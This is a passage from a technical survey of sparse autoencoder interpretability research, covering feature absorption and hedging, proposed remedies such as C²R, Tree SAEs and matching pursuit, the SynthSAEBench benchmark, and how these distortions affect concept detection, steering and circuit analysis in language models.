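where $A$ is the sum of the parent's squared activations on inputs without the child, and $B$ is the sum of the child's squared activations. On Gemma, they found a median $A/B$ of about 82, which puts the threshold near 0.1. They report that 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs met the condition. For the other 11.9%, which had little absorption, the norms would push towards more.

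With the factor $\rho^2$ included, the penalty is lowest at zero absorption. But this factor measures the similarity of the decoder directions, much as OrtSAE does. In this example, C²R acts mainly as an orthogonality penalty that is stronger for latents that fire often and strongly.

In an ablation on Gemma, the norms reduced absorption even without the similarity factor $\rho^2$, to 0.05 compared with 0.20 for BatchTopK. However, the SAE preserved Gemma's predictions much less well, and its decoder directions became more similar to one another. The norms can therefore reduce absorption on their own, but they need the similarity factor to avoid damaging the rest of the dictionary.

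### Consistency or sparsity as the cause

The lack of a consistency constraint allows an SAE to absorb a feature, but it doesn't explain why absorption would lower the SAE's loss. Jin and colleagues use the sparsity account to explain this. They prove, by the same reasoning as the earlier calculations, that L1 and TopK both favour absorption when reconstruction quality is equal.

The toy experiments also support the view that sparsity drives absorption. Chanin and colleagues' SAE recovered independent features without any consistency constraint, and absorbed a feature only when there was a hierarchy. In a similar experiment, where the child occasionally appeared without its parent, the parent's latent fired at 0.61 alongside the child's latent when the L1 coefficient was 0.005, but didn't fire at all when the coefficient was 0.02. Consistency across inputs fell only because sparsity pressure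 had increased.

Inconsistency is therefore better understood as a description of absorption than as a rival cause. A constraint on it can still be a useful remedy. These are Jin and colleagues' results on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over five training runs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100:

| SAE | Absorption (95% interval) | Mean cosine with the most similar latent | Preservation of Gemma's predictions (1 is best) |
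|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

The intervals for OrtSAE and C²R overlap, so this experiment alone doesn't establish that C²R absorbs less. But C²R also had lower absorption in five other comparisons, which covered another layer, different training data and two models with 8 billion parameters. C²R therefore probably has a small advantage. The cosine column is weaker evidence, since both methods directly penalize similarity.

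Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption in five of the six comparisons. Jin and colleagues call C²R the best method that preserves reconstruction, which excludes Matryoshka because of a difference of about 0.003 in the table's last column. At layer 20 of Gemma, the two methods preserved predictions equally well, and Matryoshka had less absorption (0.021 against 0.026). C²R had the lowest absorption on Qwen3-8B, but Matryoshka had less than C²R on Llama-3-8B (0.035 against 0.041 in their table), although Jin and colleagues say that C²R had the lowest on both 8-billion-parameter models.

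C²R can be added to other designs. Adding it to a TopK SAE lowered absorption from 0.27 to 0.08 without worsening reconstruction. It also left fewer dead latents than OrtSAE (0.9% against 4.6%).

### Building a tree into the SAE

If a child's latent can fire only when its parent's latent does, it can't replace the parent's latent. Two designs build this rule into the SAE.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small SAE to every latent of an ordinary TopK SAE. The design is based on evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a "dog" vector and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The main SAE should learn "dog", and the small SAE attached to that latent should learn the differences between breeds.

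Each small SAE works in a space of only four or eight dimensions and has 16 or 64 latents, of which one can fire at a time. It runs only if its parent's latent is active, so the extra latents add little computation. The reconstruction loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{top}} \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{\text{top}}$ is the reconstruction from the main SAE alone. The second term encourages the parents to represent useful concepts instead of merely switching their children on. There are also small penalties on activation size and on overlap between different latents' encoder and decoder directions.

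Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed them better than a TopK SAE and showed less first-letter absorption, and its absorption rose more slowly with width. It also activated more similar sets of latents for translations of the same sentence. When they compared the eight strongest latents for English and French, an average of 8.4 latents appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary SAE.

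The comparison gives the hierarchical SAE an advantage, though. Both designs keep 32 main latents, but in the hierarchical SAE each of these can activate one more. Absorption usually falls as L0 rises, so some of the improvement may come from the extra active latents.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange the latents of a single dictionary in two or four layers. Every latent below the top layer can have a parent in any earlier layer, and its activation becomes zero whenever its parent's activation is zero. The loss requires each layer, together with all the layers before it, to reconstruct the input:

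$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\lVert x - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t \Big\rVert^2 .$$

This is the Matryoshka loss with layers as the groups. The new parts are the rule about parents and a procedure for choosing each latent's parent. A latent assigned to an unsuitable parent may never fire, so training periodically moves dead latents to parents that have accumulated a large reconstruction loss relative to their number of children.

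A pair of latents can satisfy the rule without being meaningful. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for times and dates that also fired weakly on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". A latent for these political words looked like its child, because whenever the political latent fired, the times-and-dates latent fired too. They argue that the parent's decoder direction should also help reconstruct the child's concept, which the layered loss encourages.

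In their tests on GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and much less than TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than either. Since Tree and Matryoshka SAEs use the same kind of loss, their similar absorption scores suggest that the loss accounts for most of the reduction and the rule about parents adds little. But the first-letter test is less reliable on a model as small as GPT-2 Small. Tree SAEs also had more dead latents than other designs, and halfway through training Cao and colleagues removed the remaining dead ones from the tree so that they could fire freely.

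A tree also allows each latent only one parent, but "short" is a child of both "starts with S" and "adjective". If the latent for "short" has "adjective" as its parent, the rule doesn't stop it from absorbing "starts with S". *When Trees Are Not Enough* (September 2026) proposes an SAE that learns more varied graphs of features instead.

### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder computes all latents at once, so a latent can't take account of what the others have already explained. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, chooses them in sequence. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by Costa, Fel and colleagues, uses it in place of the encoder. Starting from $r_0 = x$, each step selects the latent whose decoder direction best matches what remains, then subtracts its contribution:

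$$i_t = \arg\max_i\; d_i \cdot r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_{i_t} \cdot r_t)\, d_{i_t}.$$

Training minimizes the squared length of what is left after the last step. The design has a decoder but no separate encoder weights.

Costa and colleagues expected this to suit hierarchies. Once the SAE has selected "dog" and subtracted it, nothing along that direction remains, so the next latent only has to explain what is left, such as the breed. This favours child features at right angles to their parents, while allowing features at the same level to overlap.

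However, matching pursuit can also make absorption easier. The dictionary in the tied-weights example has latents along $f_1$ and $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The first step selects the combined latent if both features are present, and the parent's latent if only the parent is present. Either way, it leaves no residual. TopK with tied weights failed on the parent-only input at $k = 2$ because the combined latent also fired. Matching pursuit subtracts the parent's contribution before the next step, which keeps the combined latent from firing, so the absorbed dictionary reconstructs both inputs with any number of steps.

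In matching pursuit, absorption also frees a step for another feature, just as it frees an active latent in TopK. This may explain why Cao and colleagues found substantially more absorption in matching pursuit SAEs than in TopK SAEs. Matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction of the designs they tested, but its latents were harder to interpret and more similar to one another.

### SynthSAEBench as a common test

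The absorption scores above come from different models, layers and limits on L0, and none of them compares latents with true features. SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, makes that comparison possible. It generates each activation as follows:

1. Choose which of the 16,384 features fire. Their base probabilities range from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and weak random correlations link them.
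2. Apply the hierarchy. There are 128 trees with three levels below the root and four children per parent, covering 10,880 features. A child can't fire without its parent, and two children of the same parent can't fire together.
3. Choose the features' strengths, so that children fire more strongly when their parents do.
4. Add up the features' directions in 768 dimensions, along with a small constant offset.

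On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would overlap about as much.

They score the dictionary by matching each latent with a different true feature and averaging the cosine similarities:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot f_i|,$$

where the sum runs over the matched pairs, $w_j$ is the latent's decoder direction, and 4,096 is the recommended width. They also compute each latent's F1 as a detector of its closest true feature. A narrow SAE could in principle score perfectly on both. As a check on the scores, Chanin built an artificial SAE from the first 4,096 true features and their exact activations, which gets 1.0 on each.

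Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. No design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but scored poorly on both measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between, with almost the same scores.

To find out why matching pursuit reconstructed so well, they varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more, which worsened reconstruction for the other designs. Matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance as overlap increased, but their MCC and F1 fell. These SAEs were apparently fitting the accidental overlaps between features. Matching pursuit can repeatedly choose whichever direction best fits the remainder, so it has more opportunities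 to do this than a simple encoder.

The ranking held in several other versions of the benchmark:

| Change to the data | Result |
|---|---|
| Trees with six levels below the root | Matryoshka still had the best latents and matching pursuit the best reconstruction; L1 did poorly on everything |
| Stronger correlations | Variance explained rose for all designs except Matryoshka; F1 fell slightly and MCC gave mixed results |
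| More complex patterns of correlation | Almost no effect |
| More variable feature strengths | F1 fell for every design; L1 had the best MCC when the variation was very large |

Matryoshka's lead may be partly due to the choice of groups. Its first prefix had 128 latents, matching the number of trees, so the root features could nearly fill the first group. The version with deeper trees also had 128 roots. For a language model, nobody knows where to put the group boundaries.

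Another test on the same benchmark produced a different order. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* measured the highest cosine similarity between true and learned features:

| SAE | Recovery at L0 20 | Recovery at L0 100 | Variance explained at L0 20 | Variance explained at L0 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 90% | 95% |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 84% | 89% |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 80% | 89% |
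| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 77% | 84% |

TopK's lead doesn't contradict the original results, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK. But Matryoshka comes last instead of first, and better reconstruction goes with better recovery. The measures differ, since under MCC, each latent can match only one feature. *Sanity Checks* also kept the training settings from its own synthetic data, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for the benchmark and revived dead Matryoshka latents with a special loss. Neither L0 in the table is close to the true value of 34. Until someone repeats the comparison with matched settings, Matryoshka's advantage is less certain than the original benchmark suggests.

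### Effects on hedging

Among the remedies in this section, only matching pursuit has results on SynthSAEBench. The others have results for absorption but not for hedging:

| Remedy | Test of absorption | Result | Test of hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied weights | Toy data with L1 | None in these tests | None |
| OrtSAE | Gemma and two 8B models | Less than BatchTopK | None in Jin and colleagues' comparison |
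| C²R | Gemma and two 8B models | Less than OrtSAE, usually more than Matryoshka | None |
| Hierarchical SAE | Gemma | Less than TopK | None reported |
| Tree SAE | GPT-2 Small | About the same as Matryoshka | None |
| Matching pursuit | GPT-2 Small | More than TopK | Indirect, through latent quality on SynthSAEBench |

SynthSAEBench tests hedging only indirectly, because its scores also reflect overlapping directions and hierarchies. But the earlier calculations suggest that neither tying the weights nor matching pursuit should help with hedging. The calculation for the narrow SAE that turned 17 degrees towards a missing child and the proof about a low L0 both already used tied weights. With a single latent, matching pursuit computes exactly the projection used in the first of those calculations.

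An orthogonality penalty doesn't change when a missing feature leaks into only one latent, because that latent's similarity to the others stays the same. The penalty may help when L0 is too low and a latent mixes in a feature that has its own latent. If the latent mixes in a small amount $\varepsilon$ of that feature, a penalty of strength $\mu$ on the squared cosine adds about $\mu\varepsilon^2$ to the loss. The reconstruction loss falls by about $2P\varepsilon$, where $P$ is the probability that the SAE drops that feature while this latent fires. The best $\varepsilon$ is then at most about $P/\mu$, so a stronger penalty reduces hedging but never removes it. C²R should behave similarly, because its similarity factor is also a squared cosine.

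Tree designs risk hedging, as Matryoshka SAEs do, because the parents have to reconstruct inputs without their children. The amount of hedging should depend on the weight given to that task. By the previous section's approximation, if a child is present a fifth of the time its parent is, the parent's decoder should contain about 0.125 of the child when the two levels have equal weight, as in a two-layer Tree SAE. Muchane and colleagues' hierarchical SAE uses a weight of 0.1, which reduces the amount to about 0.02, so it might hedge much less than the Tree SAE.

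Cao and colleagues' measure of hierarchy can't settle this. It counts a pair as successful if the parent's and child's decoder directions are both among the five most similar to a probe for the child's concept. A parent that has mixed in some of the child's direction would be more similar to that probe, so hedging could improve the score. SynthSAEBench would allow a direct check of how much of each child's true direction appears in its parent's latent. Training one of its SAEs takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 GPU.

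## What the distortions change for detection, steering and circuits

Detecting a concept uses a latent's encoder direction, while steering a model towards the concept uses the latent's decoder direction. Absorption distorts only the encoder of the parent's latent, so that latent should detect the concept less well but still work well for steering. Hedging distorts both directions, so it should affect both uses. SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods at detection and steering. Absorption and hedging are obvious possible explanations, but the evidence that either is the cause is much weaker than the evidence that SAEs underperform.

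### Detection

A latent with absorbed children has low recall, and its exceptions are hard to guess. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for US cities that doesn't fire on New York or Detroit because each has its own latent. *A is for Absorption* warns that such gaps matter most when a latent needs to catch every case, as in monitoring a model for bias or deception.

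Hedging can lower precision if the mixed-in feature sometimes appears without the main one, because the latent may then fire on the wrong inputs.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values at the last token differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

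In their "quiver of arrows" comparison, they selected the baseline that did best on validation data for each task and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the candidates. This measures whether SAE probes would help someone who already has the baselines, and it prevents researchers from choosing an SAE because it happened to do well on the test data.

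With plenty of balanced data, the procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried harder conditions, where a basis of meaningful concepts might be an advantage:

| Condition | Range tested | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little training data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | No meaningful average gain |
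| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% flipped | No meaningful average gain |
| Test data unlike the training data | Eight tasks | Often worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would have been misleading.

One of the failures in the last row resembles absorption. A latent for the phrase "living room" separated English examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. This is absorption if another latent supplies a shared "living room" direction in French. The SAE may instead have split the concept by language, or have no latent for the French phrase, and the experiment doesn't distinguish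 these explanations.

An earlier test by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. After they gave the baselines a learned way to combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

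*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey from October 2026, concludes that how the baseline is constructed matters. It compares these results with more favourable ones and finds that they do not necessarily contradict each other, since the studies also differ in which latents they select, how they combine tokens and which classifier they train.

Linear probes also beat SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a mean AUC of 0.9999 for the probes. The benchmark has exact labels and only linear features, so neither mislabelled text nor non-linear features can explain this gap.

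### Possible causes of the gap in detection

A probe that uses many latents can partly make up for absorption by giving weight to the children's latents as well as the parent's. But it can only learn to use a child's latent if that child appears in the training data. Suppose 20 absorbed children each account for 1% of a concept's occurrences, and the probe trains on 20 positive examples. Each child has an 82% chance of being absent from them, so the probe would miss about 16% of occurrences. A probe on raw activations can learn the parent's direction from the examples it has and apply it to all the children.

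Absorption should therefore hurt SAE probes most when training data is scarce. The quiver comparison can't test this prediction, because it doesn't select SAE probes that do badly on the validation data.

Other results from Kantamneni and colleagues are only indirect evidence. Probes trained on SAEs with a higher L0 performed better, as expected if absorption and hedging hurt probing, but a higher L0 also gives the probe more active latents to use. Width made little difference, perhaps because wider SAEs absorb more but hedge less and the two effects cancelled out, or perhaps because neither matters much for these tasks.

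They also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The comparison included Matryoshka SAEs, which have much less first-letter absorption than the others. If absorption caused most of the gap, Matryoshka SAEs should have done clearly better than the others, unless greater hedging cancelled the benefit.

*AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes an SAE whose latents can also take negative values, reports absorption and probing scores for the same SAEs. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the design with the most absorption had the highest probing score (0.76) and the one with the least had the lowest (0.71). On layer 14 the order was reversed. But absorption differed by at most 0.03 between designs at either layer, so both results are weak evidence about how it affects probing.

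Probing scores may also be too crude to reveal a fault in the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* froze core parts of SAEs at random values and found that single-latent probing worked about as well on them as on fully trained SAEs. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

Another possible cause is the encoder's simplicity. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example with three features, where two can be active at once. SAEs failed on a pair of features outside the training distribution, even when trained on the true feature values. Sparse coding, which searches for the best sparse combination for each input, recovered all three features. So an SAE can generalize badly even with correct training targets, which would normally rule out absorption and hedging.

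### Steering

Steering usually means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations while it generates text. This also scales up any other features that hedging has mixed into the direction. In the earlier toy example, the "dog" latent contained 0.24 times as much "labrador" as "dog". Adding "dog" at five times its normal strength would therefore also add "labrador" at 1.2 times its strength in a sentence about a labrador.

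Steering with a latent that mixes several features can produce combinations that never occur in ordinary text. If the "dog" latent contains a little of each of a hundred breeds, steering with it adds all hundred at once. If it contains a negative amount of an anti-correlated feature, steering may push that feature below zero.

Absorption should do less harm when adding a concept. The parent's decoder direction is still correct, and a child's latent that also adds the parent produces a combination that often occurs anyway, since the child implies the parent. Removing a concept is harder, because switching off the "starts with S" latent does nothing on "short", and switching off the "short" latent also removes "starts with S".

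*AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests detection and steering on the same concepts. For each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models, it takes 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE latents. A language model writes examples with and without each concept. For steering, a language-model judge rates the output from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean, so a zero on any of the three makes the total zero. These are the averages over the four layers:

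| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
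| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In detection, using labelled examples to choose the latent closed about 90% of the gap between SAEs and the best method. The main problem was therefore finding the right latent, and absorption or hedging can directly explain little of the gap. Absorption may have made some of the published labels worse, since a label based on a latent's strongest examples leaves out its exceptions. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

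Better selection didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered even worse than the SAE latents. A direction that detects a concept well may steer poorly, even if it doesn't come from an SAE.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation for this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Some latents mainly respond to the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. One latent in an early layer of Gemma fired on the word "primary". When they steered strongly with it, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in a later layer promoted the word "hair", and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

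They therefore scored each latent by how much a strong push raised the probability of the words its decoder direction promotes, and discarded latents with low scores. On AxBench, they report that this made SAE steering two to three times as good as Wu and colleagues had found:

| Layer of Gemma-2-9B | SAE in AxBench | SAE without the filter | SAE with the strictest filter | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
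| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.602 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.580 |

Part of the improvement came before any filtering. The strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, relative to the unfiltered results at each layer. Filtering also removes the latents that are hardest to steer with, so the filtered and unfiltered averages cover different sets of concepts.

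In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead relabelled the latents. They matched each latent's firing with the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent. On several sites, steering then worked about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but less well than prompting.

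Their matching score penalized false alarms much more heavily than missed cases, so a latent could score well despite failing to fire on many examples of its concept. Such latents steered well, which fits the prediction that absorption does little harm when adding a concept. SAEs with a low L0 also steered about as well as SAEs with a higher one, although a low L0 should increase hedging. Hedging was therefore probably not the main obstacle in this experiment, unless the selection had already removed the worst-affected latents.

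Steering with many latents can also compensate when a concept is divided among them. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) started with the latents that differed most between examples with and without a behaviour, then added others with similar decoder directions. Success rates rose in all 24 combinations of model, task and method, mostly by one or two percentage points. Liu et al. attribute the improvement to feature splitting. An absorbing latent like the one for "short" is only slightly similar to its parent, so this method would probably miss it.

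*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict the side effects of steering a latent from its decoder direction, its firing pattern and the latents it fires with. Screening latents in advance made steering cleaner on new text, although the aspect that improved varied by model. Hedging could cause such side effects, but so could later layers, which may activate related features even when the steered feature is clean.

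### Circuits

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model:

1. Take pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers".
2. Estimate how much the model's preference for "is" over "are" would change if each latent took its value from the other sentence.
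3. Keep the latents with an effect above some threshold, and treat the SAEs' reconstruction errors as further nodes that can join the circuit.
4. Set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

For subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half.

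Absorption makes such a circuit either larger or less accurate. Suppose a model's choice of first letter depends on a "starts with S" latent for 80% of words, and on 200 absorbing latents that each cover another 0.1%. If each latent has an effect of 6 on the words it covers, the average effect is 4.8 for the parent's latent and 0.006 for each absorbing latent. A threshold of 0.1 would keep only the parent's latent, so the circuit would look simple but fail on a fifth of the words. Covering those words would take 200 more nodes, and a circuit derived from one list of words would still miss the absorbing latents for words not on the list.

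Marks and colleagues saw a similar problem in the model's earliest layers, where components often handle specific tokens. A circuit found with one set of words might lack the components needed for another, so they measured performance only from layer 2 onwards. Absorption could contribute to this, but early layers may process individual tokens even without it.

Hedging assigns effects to the wrong node. If "labrador" has no latent and the "dog" latent contains some of the "labrador" direction, part of the effect of "labrador" will be attributed to "dog" in a circuit. In the toy example with a ratio of 0.24, the "dog" latent reconstructs a little over a quarter of "labrador" when both are present. The rest ends up in the reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues can include this error in the circuit but can't interpret it. In their experiments, removing the errors from the main stream of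 activations between layers severely damaged performance.

Later studies confirm that a concept can affect behaviour through more than its most obvious latent. In preliminary tests for *Many Are My Names* (2026), switching off one latent rarely changed the behaviour known to depend on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing a probe's direction from a model's activations flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of test statements. Switching off the 16 latents most similar to that direction flipped 6.8%, while switching off a different 16, chosen for both similarity and estimated influence on the output, flipped 12.1%. Similarity to a probe is therefore a poor guide to which latents matter, as the "short" example suggested. Neither study tested whether absorption was responsible.

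*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also changed the comparison with neurons by repeating the agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had measured neurons at the output of each MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Measuring them inside the MLP instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of MLP latents.

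They list absorption among the drawbacks of SAEs, but their experiments don't isolate it. The agreement tasks would suit a test of absorption because every plural noun implies the feature "plural". Researchers could find the nouns on which the SAE's "plural" latent doesn't fire, and check whether the circuit fails on those nouns more often than on others.

### Exploration

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the poor results concern tasks where the researcher already knows the concept. SAEs may be more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Silent exceptions should also matter less for discovery, because a latent that fires on 80% of a concept's occurrences can still suggest the concept. A researcher can then collect labels and train a better detector.

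Marks and colleagues give a clear example of this use. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier learned to rely mostly on gender. Marks and colleagues then looked at the 67 latents in its circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and switched them off. This required no data that separated gender from profession. On balanced test data, the results were:

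| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Switching off those 55 latents reduced gender accuracy almost to chance, so absorbing latents outside the circuit did not carry much of the gender signal. However, Marks and colleagues had built the bias into the data themselves, so this result doesn't show how well the method would find a bias that nobody suspected.

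Kantamneni and colleagues did find dataset problems they hadn't planted. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent for punctuation was a surprisingly good classifier because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels. Three language models voting together judged 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels to be wrong. Ordinary logistic regression later revealed both problems too, so an SAE wasn't strictly necessary, but the latents had suggested where to look.

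SAEs have also helped outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) found separate latents for clean and auxiliary activity. Principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, had merged the two into one direction. But no single latent passed the tests for detecting errors in the reconstructed angle, even though a linear probe predicted those errors with an AUC of 0.925. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

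### How to test whether the distortions are responsible

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues "suspect" that hedging is one of the core reasons SAEs underperform supervised methods. An experiment to confirm this would have to reduce hedging while leaving everything else unchanged.

The two copies of an SAE used to measure hedging degree, one with new latents and one without, already provide most of what such an experiment needs. Researchers could compare how well the old latents in each copy detect and steer concepts with known labels. If hedging is responsible, the old latents should do both better in the copy with new latents. Steering would be a more reliable test than detection, because a new latent may absorb a parent feature, which makes the parent's latent a worse detector without changing its decoder direction.

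For absorption, researchers could take the inputs that a linear probe classifies correctly but the main latent misses, add the absorbing latents to the detector, and measure how much recall improves on new text. As a control, they could add the same number of other active latents instead, since any extra latents might help a little.

Synthetic data allows a more direct test. On SynthSAEBench, researchers could keep the features' directions and frequencies but remove the hierarchies and correlations, then retrain the SAEs. Hierarchy and correlation could not explain any gap that remained between SAEs and probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlation strength but left the hierarchies in place.

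## Whether there are true features for a dictionary to distort

Describing absorption and hedging as distortions assumes there was a correct dictionary for the SAE to learn. In toy data there is one, because the experimenters made it. For a language model, nobody has a list of the true features, and it isn't obvious that such a list exists.

*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) roughly defines a true feature as a linear direction that encodes one reasonably coherent quantity. It plays a causal role, so switching it on or off changes the model's output in an understandable way. It is also atomic, meaning the sum of two true features isn't automatically a third. The experiments described so far each test only part of this definition.

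### Three standards of correctness

| What researchers compare the latent with | Results that rely on it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Features planted in synthetic data | Absorption and hedging in toy models, mixing at a low L0, SynthSAEBench | The data are artificial |
| A human concept that a labelled probe detects | Precision and recall, SAEBench's absorption score, comparisons with probes | The model may not use what the probe detects |
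| A direction the network causally uses | The ablations on "short" | Needs a behaviour to measure |

The original absorption rate combines the last two, because it uses both a probe and ablation.

Hedging degree uses none of the three, since it only compares an SAE with a slightly wider copy of itself. It can show that existing latents change when the SAE gains new ones, but not that the changed directions are closer to anything in the language model. The claim that hedged latents in language models are wrong therefore rests mainly on the analogy with planted features.

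The post *Are the features learned by the model the same* proposes a stricter standard: features should be a property of the model's weights and recognizable without the full dataset. SAE latents don't generally meet it, because they depend on how often features occur in the SAE's training text. If researchers removed "short" from that text, the language model would be the same, but the SAE would probably have no latent for the word, so no latent would absorb its first letter.

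### Absorption as an alternative description

An absorbed dictionary can reconstruct every activation exactly, with fewer active latents than the faithful one. Judged only on reconstruction and sparsity, it is therefore at least as good a description.

This objection is quite strong for the toy model, whose parent and child features produce only three kinds of activation: nothing, $f_1$ (on 20% of inputs) and $f_1 + f_2$ (on 5%). Suppose another experimenter plants two different features, $f_1$ and $g = f_1 + f_2$, which never occur together, and gives them the same frequencies. The two datasets are identical, so no one can tell from the activations which pair of features is the true one. But by the second experimenter's standard, the absorbed SAE is correct and the faithful one is wrong, because it splits $g$ between two latents.

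This exact tie depends on a strict hierarchy and fixed strengths. If the parent's strength varies independently of the child's, or the child sometimes appears alone, no single latent can rebuild all the inputs that contain the child, so the original pair describes the data better. SAEs still showed absorption in experiments on both cases, so absorption also occurs where the alternative is less accurate.

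In the strict case, the evidence has to come from what the network does with the activation. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, ablating that latent no longer affected the model's spelling, so the model was using the direction the probe had found across S words. A faithful dictionary can describe this with one rule, that the "starts with S" latent promotes the answer S. An absorbed dictionary uses fewer latents per token but needs a further rule for every absorbing latent.

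Another reply is that a latent's label can be wrong about when the latent fires, whatever the network uses and even if it has no true features. People label a latent from examples on which it fires, so the label leaves out the exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent that fires on 95% of words that start with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Someone who tests such a latent on 20 random S words has a 36% chance of seeing no failure. Chanin and colleagues call this mismatch between label and firing an interpretability illusion in *A is for Absorption*.

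### How far the reply reaches

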